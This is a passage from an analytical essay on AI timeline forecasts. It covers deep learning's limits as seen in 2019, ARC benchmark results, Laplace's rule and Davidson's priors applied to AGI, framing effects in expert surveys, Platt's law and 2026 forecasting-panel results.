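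These papers gave a careful reader in 2019 good reason to think that deep learning was missing something important. The best systems had faults that would keep a machine from doing most people's jobs: they needed hundreds of times more practice than people, lost much of their apparent understanding when someone added a sentence, and failed on problems only slightly different from the ones they had trained on.

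### From "cannot yet" to "not for decades"

Marcus did more than the others to explain why the faults would be hard to fix. He thought they came from the method itself, so more data would not fix them. Hinton and LeCun were recommending unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. In LeCun's preferred version, the network is trained to predict the next frame of a video. Marcus considered this useful but insufficient, and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". He wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols.

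So the two sides largely agreed about the faults but disagreed about how to fix them. Marcus's best evidence was that the failure to generalise had lasted from 1997 to 2017. But by his own account deep learning attracted little notice until 2012, so few people were working on the problem for most of that time. The misread stop signs are a better example of a problem that persisted despite real effort, but four years without a solution is weak evidence that a problem will take forty years to solve.

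Others also expected the field to need new methods. In December 2017 Chollet wrote that vision and speech, deep learning's greatest successes, had "entered diminishing returns territory". Hinton told the news site Axios that year that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the procedure networks use to adjust their connections, which he had helped to pioneer. According to Axios, he suggested that researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods. Because a founder of deep learning doubted its central procedure, long forecasts from this period don't look like a product of bad memories of the AI winters.

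Even so, these researchers gave no estimate of how long the new methods would take, so anyone who drew a forecast of 2060 from their papers had to estimate the timing separately. Marcus wrote that if people could build systems that set their own goals and reasoned more abstractly, "major progress might quickly follow." Chollet called his claims about ARC "highly speculative" and expected to learn soon whether they were right. Irpan saw no reason why deep reinforcement learning couldn't work with more time. He listed ways it might, from better hardware to learned reward functions, and told readers to ask him again in a few years.

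The number of limits may also have misled people, because ten unsolved problems sound like ten long research programmes. Suppose that each problem has an even chance of being solved within fifteen years. The chance that researchers solve all ten in that time is one in 1,024 if the problems are unrelated, but one in two if they are all symptoms of one underlying problem. Marcus said that many of the limits he listed came from one problem, the failure to generalise beyond the training data, so his own diagnosis implied that a single advance might remove several at once. That is a reason for a wide forecast, with a substantial chance of an early date as well as a late one. The 2016 survey's median and its 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 are compatible with such a forecast, but a flat "not for decades" is not.

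Marcus did mention the winters, warning that overhyping AI could bring on another like the one after Lighthill's report. But he offered that as a reason not to promise too much, and the ten limits he listed did not depend on that history. A researcher could therefore have reached a long forecast from the technical evidence alone. We can't infer from this how many of the survey respondents did so, since a person may know the evidence and still be influenced by something else.

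Irpan is one of the few people who wrote down both the limits and his dates. In 2015 he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2045, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. His 10% date was thirty years away, far later than the survey's. In 2020 he moved the 10% date forward to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045, and kept the 90% date at 2070. He was now giving more weight to improvements in tools, computing power and unsupervised learning, though in 2018 he had doubted that hardware would fix everything. His median moved by only five years, but the gap between his 10% and 50% dates doubled from five years to ten, which makes sense for someone who has realised that the obstacles might be overcome sooner than they seem.

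A forecast can depend entirely on views about the barriers to progress. *Updating my AI timelines* describes another such change of mind, by a forecaster who had offered to bet against people with short timelines and then moved towards their view within the year. The first reason it lists is that the forecaster had come to see the barriers differently.

### What became of the limits

Scaling, which means giving a model more compute, data and parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged, removed much of the trouble with language. The history in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) starts from the Transformer, a network design published in 2017. Developers then kept improving language models for years without further changes to the design, "purely by increasing training data and training compute". (Chollet co-founded the foundation, so this isn't the judgement of an enthusiast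 for scaling.)

In 2018 Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried using deep learning on such questions, and he took them as a sign that AI needed "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside deep learning. Any chatbot can now answer both questions. The models behind today's chatbots learned mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text, which is close to what LeCun had proposed for video. The people who trusted unsupervised learning were closer to the truth than Marcus on the disagreement that mattered most for the forecast dates.

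People can still deliberately find inputs that make current models fail, and a higher average score doesn't prove that a model will withstand such attacks. But the other premise of the argument from limits, that HLMI must be free of this weakness, is doubtful. HLMI only has to outperform human workers, who keep their jobs despite falling for optical illusions and fraudulent emails. A few jobs do require resistance to attack, so the weakness supports long forecasts somewhat, but much less than the example of a turtle mistaken for a rifle suggests.

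Reinforcement learning improved partly because researchers stopped using it to train models from scratch. Two years after Irpan's post, Chen Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of the problems Irpan raised, including the need for so much practice. Later, developers applied reinforcement learning to language models already trained on large amounts of text, producing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Irpan had listed this approach among his possible futures, with reinforcement learning used only as the last step, after a faster method had taught the basics.

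His complaint that rewards are hard to specify has held up better. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Programming and mathematics often allow such checks, but much other work doesn't, and there it is still hard to say precisely what you want.

Scaling took longest to work on ARC. The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. Chollet had expected roughly this approach to work, and it dominated for three years without coming close to human level. Large language models also did poorly, and as of March 2026 they still did if they had to answer without reasoning first. The breakthrough came in 2024, when competitors reached 53.5% with networks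 that kept training during the test, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed what reasoning models could do.

Chollet was right that the systems of 2019 needed a new method and that larger versions of them would not be enough. But a forecaster who agreed with him and expected the new method to take decades would have been badly wrong, because developers produced it in about five years by building on their existing language models.

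But the ARC scores may overstate the newer models' abilities. The foundation believes that developers, on purpose or not, trained them on huge numbers of similar puzzles. It noticed Google's Gemini 3 using ARC's own code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, when the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code. Chollet had warned in 2019 that ARC might turn out to have unintelligent shortcuts, and a model trained on millions of similar puzzles doesn't need to handle much novelty.

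The foundation therefore built a harder test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Its designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which makes the test a fair successor to the Frostbite comparison. In spring 2026 the best models did very badly on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%.

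Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% through an interface that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. With that interface, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures came from tests on roughly 500 members of the public and counted only those who completed the level, so the comparison doesn't favour the model.

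Astra had learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so in total it still needed a great deal of data. But Lake and colleagues had already accepted that people bring prior knowledge to new problems, and had asked how a machine might do the same. Training on an enormous amount of earlier material turned out to be one way to give a machine that knowledge.

Marcus had said that AI would need explicit symbols, and Astra used them heavily. In its notes, it kept track of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which moves should come next. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver and added modules for combat and for patrols that moved. But the model produced this symbolic machinery itself, whereas Marcus had expected researchers to supply it.

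Some of the gap remains. HLMI also has to be cheaper than people, and a full run with the better interface cost about $19,000, while people in the tests earned roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also based a forecast on the limits of the systems they had seen. Before the launch, they expected that even an AI able to finish a game would need many more actions than a person, and that this difference would continue to separate humans from machines. The forecast was reasonable given those systems, but it proved wrong within the year.

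## What sixty years of failure implied

A forecaster in 2016 could also have set aside what deep learning could and couldn't do, and asked only how long people had been trying to build AGI. AI became a field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and AGI was one of its central aims from the start. Sixty years later, nobody had built it. That record might be evidence for a long forecast, or it might only be an anchor that keeps a forecaster's estimate from moving.

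### When failure is evidence

Failure is evidence for one view of a problem over another if it was more likely on that view. Suppose one researcher thinks each year of work has a 5% chance of producing AGI, and a second thinks the chance is 0.5%. The probability of sixty straight failures is about 5% on the first view and 74% on the second, so the record favours the second by sixteen to one. But it favours a third researcher, who puts the yearly chance at 0.1%, over the second by less than 1.3 to one. Sixty years without success were a good reason to give up the hopes of the 1960s, but too little evidence to tell a problem that takes a couple of centuries from one that takes a thousand years.

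The calculation also assumes that the coming years will resemble the past ones. Sixty years of failure show that the problem is hard, but reveal little about whether better tools could solve it. A programmer in the 1970s may have failed because no method would have worked on the computers of the time, and that failure is little evidence of what a modern data centre can do. Forecasters are anchoring on the record if they keep saying "decades away" after the methods and hardware have changed, without asking which past failures are still relevant.

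### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a run of identical results into a forecast. As *Laplace's Rule of Succession* recounts, he applied it to the sun, which had risen every day for 5,000 years, and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise the next day.

To apply the rule to AGI, assume that every year has the same chance p of success, that nobody knows p, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of that over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). By the same sum, the probability of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years will fail too, given that n already have:

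chance of no success in the next m years = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With n = 60, the probability of no success in the next m years is 61/(61 + m), which falls to one half when m is 61. The median is therefore 61 years after 2016, or 2077. The aggregate forecast in the 2016 survey was 2061, sixteen years earlier. The two are close in the near term. The rule gives a 13% chance of success by 2025, and the survey gave 10%.

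So someone who had never heard of an AI winter could have given a longer forecast than the typical respondent, knowing only when the field began and that it had not yet succeeded. Bias is not needed to explain a long forecast, though few respondents are likely to have done this calculation.

### Counting compute instead of years

To use Laplace's rule, a forecaster has to choose how long a trial lasts, and the choice affects the result. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who counts the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too, while a colleague who counts ten yearly trials gets 52%. To avoid this problem, the paper recommends a continuous version in which the chance of no success for another t years, after T years without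 any, is T/(T + t). For an AGI forecast made in 2016, switching to the continuous version makes only a modest difference. Counting six failed decades as six trials gives a median of 2086, and the continuous version gives 2076.

Counting trials by compute instead of time makes a much larger difference. If AI improves mainly because developers train models with more compute, a tenfold increase in compute is a more natural trial than a year. Visual Capitalist's *Charted history exponential growth in AI computation* lists the Perceptron, a simple neural network of 1957–58, at 695,000 operations. One of the largest training runs of 2016 was for Google's translation system, which OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates at 6.9 × 10^21 operations. The second figure is about 10^16 times the first, so sixteen tenfold steps had failed to produce AGI, and by the rule the median is seventeen more.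 Even if the older estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, the count would change by only one.

The date then depends on how quickly developers take those steps. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the compute used to train 123 milestone systems doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and every 5.7 months after that. It treated the largest models, beginning with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate group whose compute doubled every 9.9 months. OpenAI had earlier estimated, from fewer systems, that compute grew tenfold a year from 2012.

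| One trial | Failed by 2016 | Assumed pace | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 60 | One a year | 2077 |
| A tenfold increase in compute | 16 | Doubling every 21.3 months, as before 2010 | 2116 |
| The same | 16 | Doubling every 9.9 months, as for the largest models | 2063 |
| The same | 16 | Doubling every 5.7 months, as for most models since 2010 | 2043 |
| The same | 16 | Tenfold a year | 2033 |

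The same record of failure gives medians 83 years apart. At the old pace of growth, counting compute gives a later date than counting years. The early dates come from the acceleration after 2010, and OpenAI didn't publish its analysis of that acceleration until 2018. A respondent in 2016 who wanted the figures would have had to work them out from individual papers.

The early dates also assume that growth continues for seventeen steps, which nobody could pay for. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. That left room for five or six tenfold increases in spending. The rest would have to come from cheaper computing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate each further step takes nearly six years,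 and the median moves to the early 2080s, unless better algorithms also count toward the steps.

Even then, counting compute instead of years raises the estimated chance of early success. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly five steps beyond 2016. A forecaster who counted compute and foresaw that growth would have given AGI a 22% chance of arriving by 2026, compared with 14% for one who counted years.

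A forecaster who counts years might also give the winters less weight, on the grounds that fewer people were trying. The compute figures offer little support for that, since OpenAI found that AI winters and periods of excitement had only a small effect on the compute researchers used to train models.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule has another weakness. If every value of p was equally plausible in 1956, the field had a 50% chance of building AGI in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021) tried to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what probability of AGI someone should assign if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only what resources went into AI research each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as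 any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson kept Laplace's structure but treated four of its assumptions as choices: the date from which to count failures, the definition of a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and how quickly failures should change that probability. In his preferred version, if the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

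To choose N, Davidson listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He also used data on well-known mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He estimated that technologies capable of transforming work and society appear less than once in 130 years. He considered all these comparisons weak. For a trial of one calendar year, he settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central guess.

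If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, sixty years of failure lower it only to 1/360. Nearly all the pessimism therefore comes from the initial guess about how hard AGI is. So Davidson was sceptical of the argument that AGI must be far off because people have been trying for a long time. In his framework, the failures mainly count against very short timelines. With each year counted as one trial, his central guess gives a median of 2375 as of 2016, so 2061 looks early by comparison.

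He then tried defining a trial instead as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers had ever done, or as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Both definitions give higher probabilities, because these resources were growing unusually fast. The number of AI papers, for example, had been rising by about 11% a year, while the American research workforce as a whole had grown by 4.3%. The table gives his probabilities of AGI by 2036.

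| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts around the time when, by one estimate, computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. This late start leaves out most of the failures. The compute row also depends on future spending. Davidson averaged a cautious assumption, that the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million, with an aggressive one of $100 billion. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses data up to July 2026 to show that the most expensive runs have already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers passed the cautious figure about ten years early.

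For his overall forecast, Davidson gave the three definitions equal initial weight and reserved 10% for the chance that AGI is impossible. He got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100. Even the high estimate for 2100 is below the 50% that the 2016 respondents gave for 2061. Those respondents must have been relying on something more encouraging than the field's history, such as their own sense of its progress.

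One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, objected that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, so nobody can sensibly give it a probability. The objection is serious because the report's results depend on this probability more than on any other number. But anyone who argues informally from sixty years of failure needs a similar assumption and usually doesn't state it.

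Davidson also left out what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving, and what researchers expected. He meant his probabilities as a starting point for people to combine with that evidence. Without it, the method oddly lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6% once 2025 ends without AGI, regardless of how much the models have improved.

### Failed attempts and failed predictions

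People often conflate two kinds of failure in AI's history. Researchers tried to build AGI and didn't succeed, which is evidence about how hard AGI is. Some of them, such as Simon and Good, also wrongly predicted early success, and those errors bear on how far to trust such predictions. The attempts would have failed even if nobody had made a forecast, and Laplace's rule, which uses only the record of attempts, would still give 2077.

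A failed prediction shouldn't by itself make AGI seem further away. Optimists who say "ten years" whether AGI is near or far are no more informative than experts who always say "fifty years", so a forecaster should rely on the other evidence. Choosing a later date than that evidence supports because the optimists were wrong treats their forecasts as evidence for the opposite of what they predicted. AGI's failure to appear by the promised year is evidence about its difficulty, but the count of failed attempts already includes that year.

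The same reasoning leads to an objection about double counting. A researcher in 2016 might believe, from the technical evidence, that AGI is twenty years away, but double the figure to forty when answering a survey because the field's early forecasts were far too optimistic. A reader who knows the same history then doubles the survey answer and concludes that AGI is eighty years away. The history could justify one correction, but the forecast now contains two. Combining survey answers with Davidson's probabilities carries a similar risk, since the respondents also knew that the field had been trying since the 1950s.

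This objection would support the underreaction view if respondents had already corrected for early optimism and then made their forecasts even later because of the old embarrassments. It also depends on someone being able to know how large the correction should have been, but in 2016 nobody knew which unit of trial was right. If years were the right unit, the record supported 2077, so respondents who said 2061 had not overcorrected. The record supported 2033 if compute was the right unit and would keep growing tenfold a year, in which case their forecast was nearly thirty years too late.

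A forecaster who didn't know whether to measure progress by time or by compute could have given each half the weight. The combined median is 2048 if compute grows tenfold a year, 2069 if it grows at the pace of the largest models, and about 2079 if growth slows when budgets run out. The survey's 2061 falls within that range. Showing from the record of failure that respondents underreacted would require evidence from 2016 or earlier that compute was a better measure of progress than time and that compute would keep growing rapidly.

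## The view that the survey answers were not considered forecasts

Calculations like these apply to the 2016 respondents only if they weighed some evidence before answering, and perhaps most of them didn't. The question about when machines would do everything better than people was part of a twelve-minute questionnaire. On this view, most respondents had no model of how AGI would arrive and gave a number that sounded sensible. Calling their median either biased or sound would then be misleading, since little reasoning went into it.

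The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes this case in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He points out that many respondents had spent their careers on work such as computer vision or robot arms, and may never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military. Those polled presumably knew that the words meant the same thing, but they were forming an opinion on the spot, so the wording could influence it.

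### 45 years or 122

The 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Most respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated when full automation of labor would be possible, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

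HLMI requires machines to do every task, including those in every occupation, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. Yet the combined answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122. Among respondents asked for the chance within twenty years, the median answers were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, according to AI Impacts.

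A second framing effect, or change in the answer caused by wording alone, appeared in nearly the whole survey. People asked for the chance of an event within a fixed number of years gave later forecasts than people asked how many years it would take to reach a given chance. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both questions. The table compares the AI Impacts medians at the same number of years after 2016.

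| What machines could do | Within | Chance, from people asked for years | Chance, from people asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace truck drivers | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Replace retail salespeople | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Replace surgeons | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| Replace AI researchers | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| Every occupation | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

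The two groups agreed about truck drivers, at least for the next ten years. Companies were already testing self-driving vehicles in 2016, so respondents may well have already had an opinion. The groups disagreed far more about AI research, even though it was the job they knew best.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. Their regression implies that people asked for years gave timelines about 43% shorter than people asked for probabilities. They report 57%, apparently because they read a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. They warn that none of their predictors would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but this effect had also appeared in 2016.

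Respondents may have had views even though the framing of the question affected their answers. Psychologists had already found that people give different answers in other kinds of forecasting when asked for years rather than probabilities. These effects seem to be especially large for remote events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other unlikely events to guide them.

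Also, more thought would not necessarily have produced earlier dates. The people who gave 122 years had just worked through four occupations and picked one that would be hard to automate, so they had arguably considered the question more carefully than the people who gave 45 years.

### How much had they thought about it?

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive. About 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal", 28% a moderate amount, and 33% a little or very little. This is the best evidence against the claim that most people answered without much thought. However, people may overstate how much they have thought about a subject, and those who have thought about it may still not have a model to base a forecast on.

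Other answers look less considered. AI Impacts found that forecasts varied widely, but more than half of respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. People who had often discussed the question with colleagues would probably have known that the disagreement was larger. The survey also asked about 32 milestones, each a specific task such as folding laundry. For 15 of them, the median time to a 50% chance was exactly ten years. These milestones included writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift, working out the laws of physics in a virtual world, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. It is hard to believe that anyone's model of progress predicted the same wait for all of them, but a person who is unsure will also choose a round number.

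Answers also varied with where respondents had gone to university. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. Both groups published at the same conferences and could read the same papers, so differences in the technical evidence are unlikely to explain the 44-year gap.

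People who forecast from a model of AI progress should also tend to expect HLMI sooner if they expect nearer milestones sooner. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between when a researcher expected the milestones and when the same researcher expected HLMI. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the test could have missed a weak correlation. But the average forecasts show a similar pattern. Between 2016 and 2019, the dates for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, including a shift from 2059 to 2034 for writing a bestselling novel, while the date for HLMI hardly changed.

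### Platt's law

If people choose a number of years that sounds sensible, they may give the same number whenever someone asks. The forecast date then moves a year later every year. This pattern is often called Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, and is usually stated as "AI is always about thirty years away".

Platt's original remark was slightly different. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but noted that, as Platt had pointed out, enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

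Yudkowsky later used Platt's Law to criticize forecasts made in 2020, arguing that "thirty years" was still the figure that sounded reasonable to forecasters. In the discussion *I feel like a big crux is whether Platt's Law is true*, one commenter found a median of roughly 35 years in recorded predictions since 1994, while another replied that Yudkowsky's arguments would still hold without the law. Alexander thinks thirty years is appealing because it is close enough to interest the audience but far enough off that nobody will ask which current research could lead to AGI.

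A rolling horizon isn't always a mistake. If a task has a 6.7% chance of being solved each year, regardless of earlier failures, the median solution date is ten years away, and it is still ten years away after six years without success. Under Laplace's rule, the median date moves back even faster, by two years for each year of failure. A rolling horizon is an underreaction when the forecaster ignores evidence of progress.

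### Ninety-five published predictions

The usual evidence that people predict AI at a fixed distance in the future comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 95 published timelines. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* classed 62 of the predictors as experts and the other 33 as amateurs, such as journalists and writers. It also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people expect a great technology to arrive just before they die. Of 37 predictions that Sotala could check, only six fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

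Armstrong suggested in the same post that the distance is shorter because hardly anyone checks old predictions. Forecasters would then not need to choose dates after their own retirement, only dates far enough away for people to forget what they predicted.

The paper mistakenly reported that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would suggest that expertise contributed nothing. This was its most quoted result. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post of the same title, explaining that the false conclusion came from a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant.

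That error doesn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years, but the choice of sample might. Armstrong counted each survey as one prediction, using its median expert. A commenter on his post objected that this threw away information. The dataset had no pre-1990 prediction of more than fifty years, yet the commenter recalled an older survey in which experts had given such answers. Published predictions also come disproportionately from people with something exciting to announce. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimates that this makes public statements less than a decade too optimistic, and finds only weak evidence that people favour a fixed period of 20 to 30 years.

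### The same questions six years later

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated its survey with nearly identical questions, and Alexander compared the two sets of milestone dates. The median change would have been zero if respondents had kept to the same dates, and six years if they had kept to the same number of years until each milestone. The actual median change was three years later.

The mean slipped by only about one year because the forecasts for three tasks moved much closer. Proving publishable theorems moved 29 years closer, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition 24 years, and writing a bestselling novel 14 years. Researchers could evidently change their minds a great deal about particular tasks. Some of the slippage was also justified, since the 2016 panel had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and that hadn't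 happened.

That excuse doesn't apply to tasks AI had already done. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and the three judges who graded the milestones counted this as success. The 2022 panel expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027. It also expected AI to sort new images into classes and write simple sorting programs in 2025, though Alexander dates both to 2021.

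Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already achieved. Alexander checked this against five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. These tasks had not already been achieved, yet the panel put them four to ten years away, about as far as the other tasks. Few respondents could have known that ChatGPT was coming, so the poker answer is the worse mistake, though a computer-vision researcher may not follow poker. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so the slippage mostly reflects different people choosing similar numbers of years.

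Zhang and colleagues' smaller follow-up avoids that problem because some of the same people answered the original HLMI question in both 2016 and 2019. They could match 49 pairs of answers. The 27 respondents asked for years gave a median of 47 years in 2016 and 40 in 2019, so the date moved from 2063 to 2059. The 22 asked for probabilities put the chance of HLMI within forty years at 22% in 2016, but only 10% in 2019.

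A rolling horizon would have left both figures unchanged, and a fixed date would have raised the second slightly because the forty years now ended later. Instead, after three years of rapid progress, one group became a little more optimistic and the other much more pessimistic. The first change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86), and the second is less likely to be (p = 0.03), though it comes from 22 people. The follow-up shows no sign that these respondents, as a group, moved their forecasts earlier in response to the progress.

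The headline forecast for HLMI fits a rolling horizon worse than the milestone forecasts do. A pure rolling horizon would have moved it from 2061 to 2067 by 2022, but in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) it was slightly earlier than 2061. A rolling horizon also would not explain why the forecast date became much earlier in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

The earlier answers could have been unconsidered despite that fall if ChatGPT made people think about the question for the first time. Alexander quotes a similar explanation from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, for sudden shifts on the forecasting site Metaculus. Kokotajlo suggested that striking events lead people to revisit their timelines, even if the arguments that change their minds were available earlier. But the inconsistency between the two definitions remained after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 respondents expected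 full automation in 2116, 69 years after HLMI.

### Why forty and not fifteen?

This view can explain underreaction to new evidence without appealing to memories of the AI winters. Someone who answers "forty years" without much thought in 2012 may do the same in 2019, ignoring the seven years of evidence in between. The view also weakens the defence that respondents had good technical reasons for their answers, since forecasts based on such reasons should not depend on whether the question mentions tasks or occupations.

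However, careful forecasters have made similar errors, so lack of thought can't be the whole explanation. Metaculus users compete for accuracy and argue over details, yet after GPT-3 they cut about twenty years from one AGI forecast and then added fifteen back, for what Alexander calls "approximately no reason". In a more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems.

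A lack of thought also doesn't show whether the forecasts were too early or too late. Wiblin and Harris (2018) report in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* that Grace regards such expert guesses as only weak evidence. Alexander warns against treating a bad forecast as proof that AI will come earlier or later than predicted.

The view also doesn't explain why forty years seemed sensible to respondents. Published predictions clustered at 15 to 25 years, Platt's law predicts forecasts of about thirty, and the 2016 respondents gave forty or ninety depending on the question. The optimism of people who publish predictions may explain some of the difference. The rest may be because respondents knew about the limits of deep learning, repeated a number from an earlier survey, or felt that fifteen years would sound like hype. A researcher who says forty because fifteen would sound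 like one of Herbert Simon's failed predictions has been influenced by the field's history, even if they answered quickly.

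## The view that the long forecasts may still be right

Nobody knows yet whether researchers who said forty years were wrong, though people who ask why they said it usually assume so. The 2016 median forecast of 2061 was for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, including fitting a boiler and lifting a patient out of bed. As of December 2026, no machine comes close to doing all of that.

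If the forecasts turn out to be right, there is no error for the AI winters to explain. Several well-known researchers still argue against early dates, but their claims differ, and some don't imply a date as late as 2061.

### A panel of experts in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can do most non-physical work better than most professionals. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost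 no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

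The 2050 figure is conditional, so it leaves out the futures in which the panel never agrees, or agrees only after 2100. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

That is 40%, so 2050 isn't the year by which this person gives AGI an even chance. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

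LEAP's 2057 forecast for AGI is only four years before the 2016 median of 2061 for HLMI, and LEAP's AGI is mostly an easier target. It leaves out physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost more than a person. Someone who expects it in 2057 will probably expect HLMI later, so these answers don't make the 2016 median look too late. But the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for HLMI itself, so experts don't agree that it is so far off.

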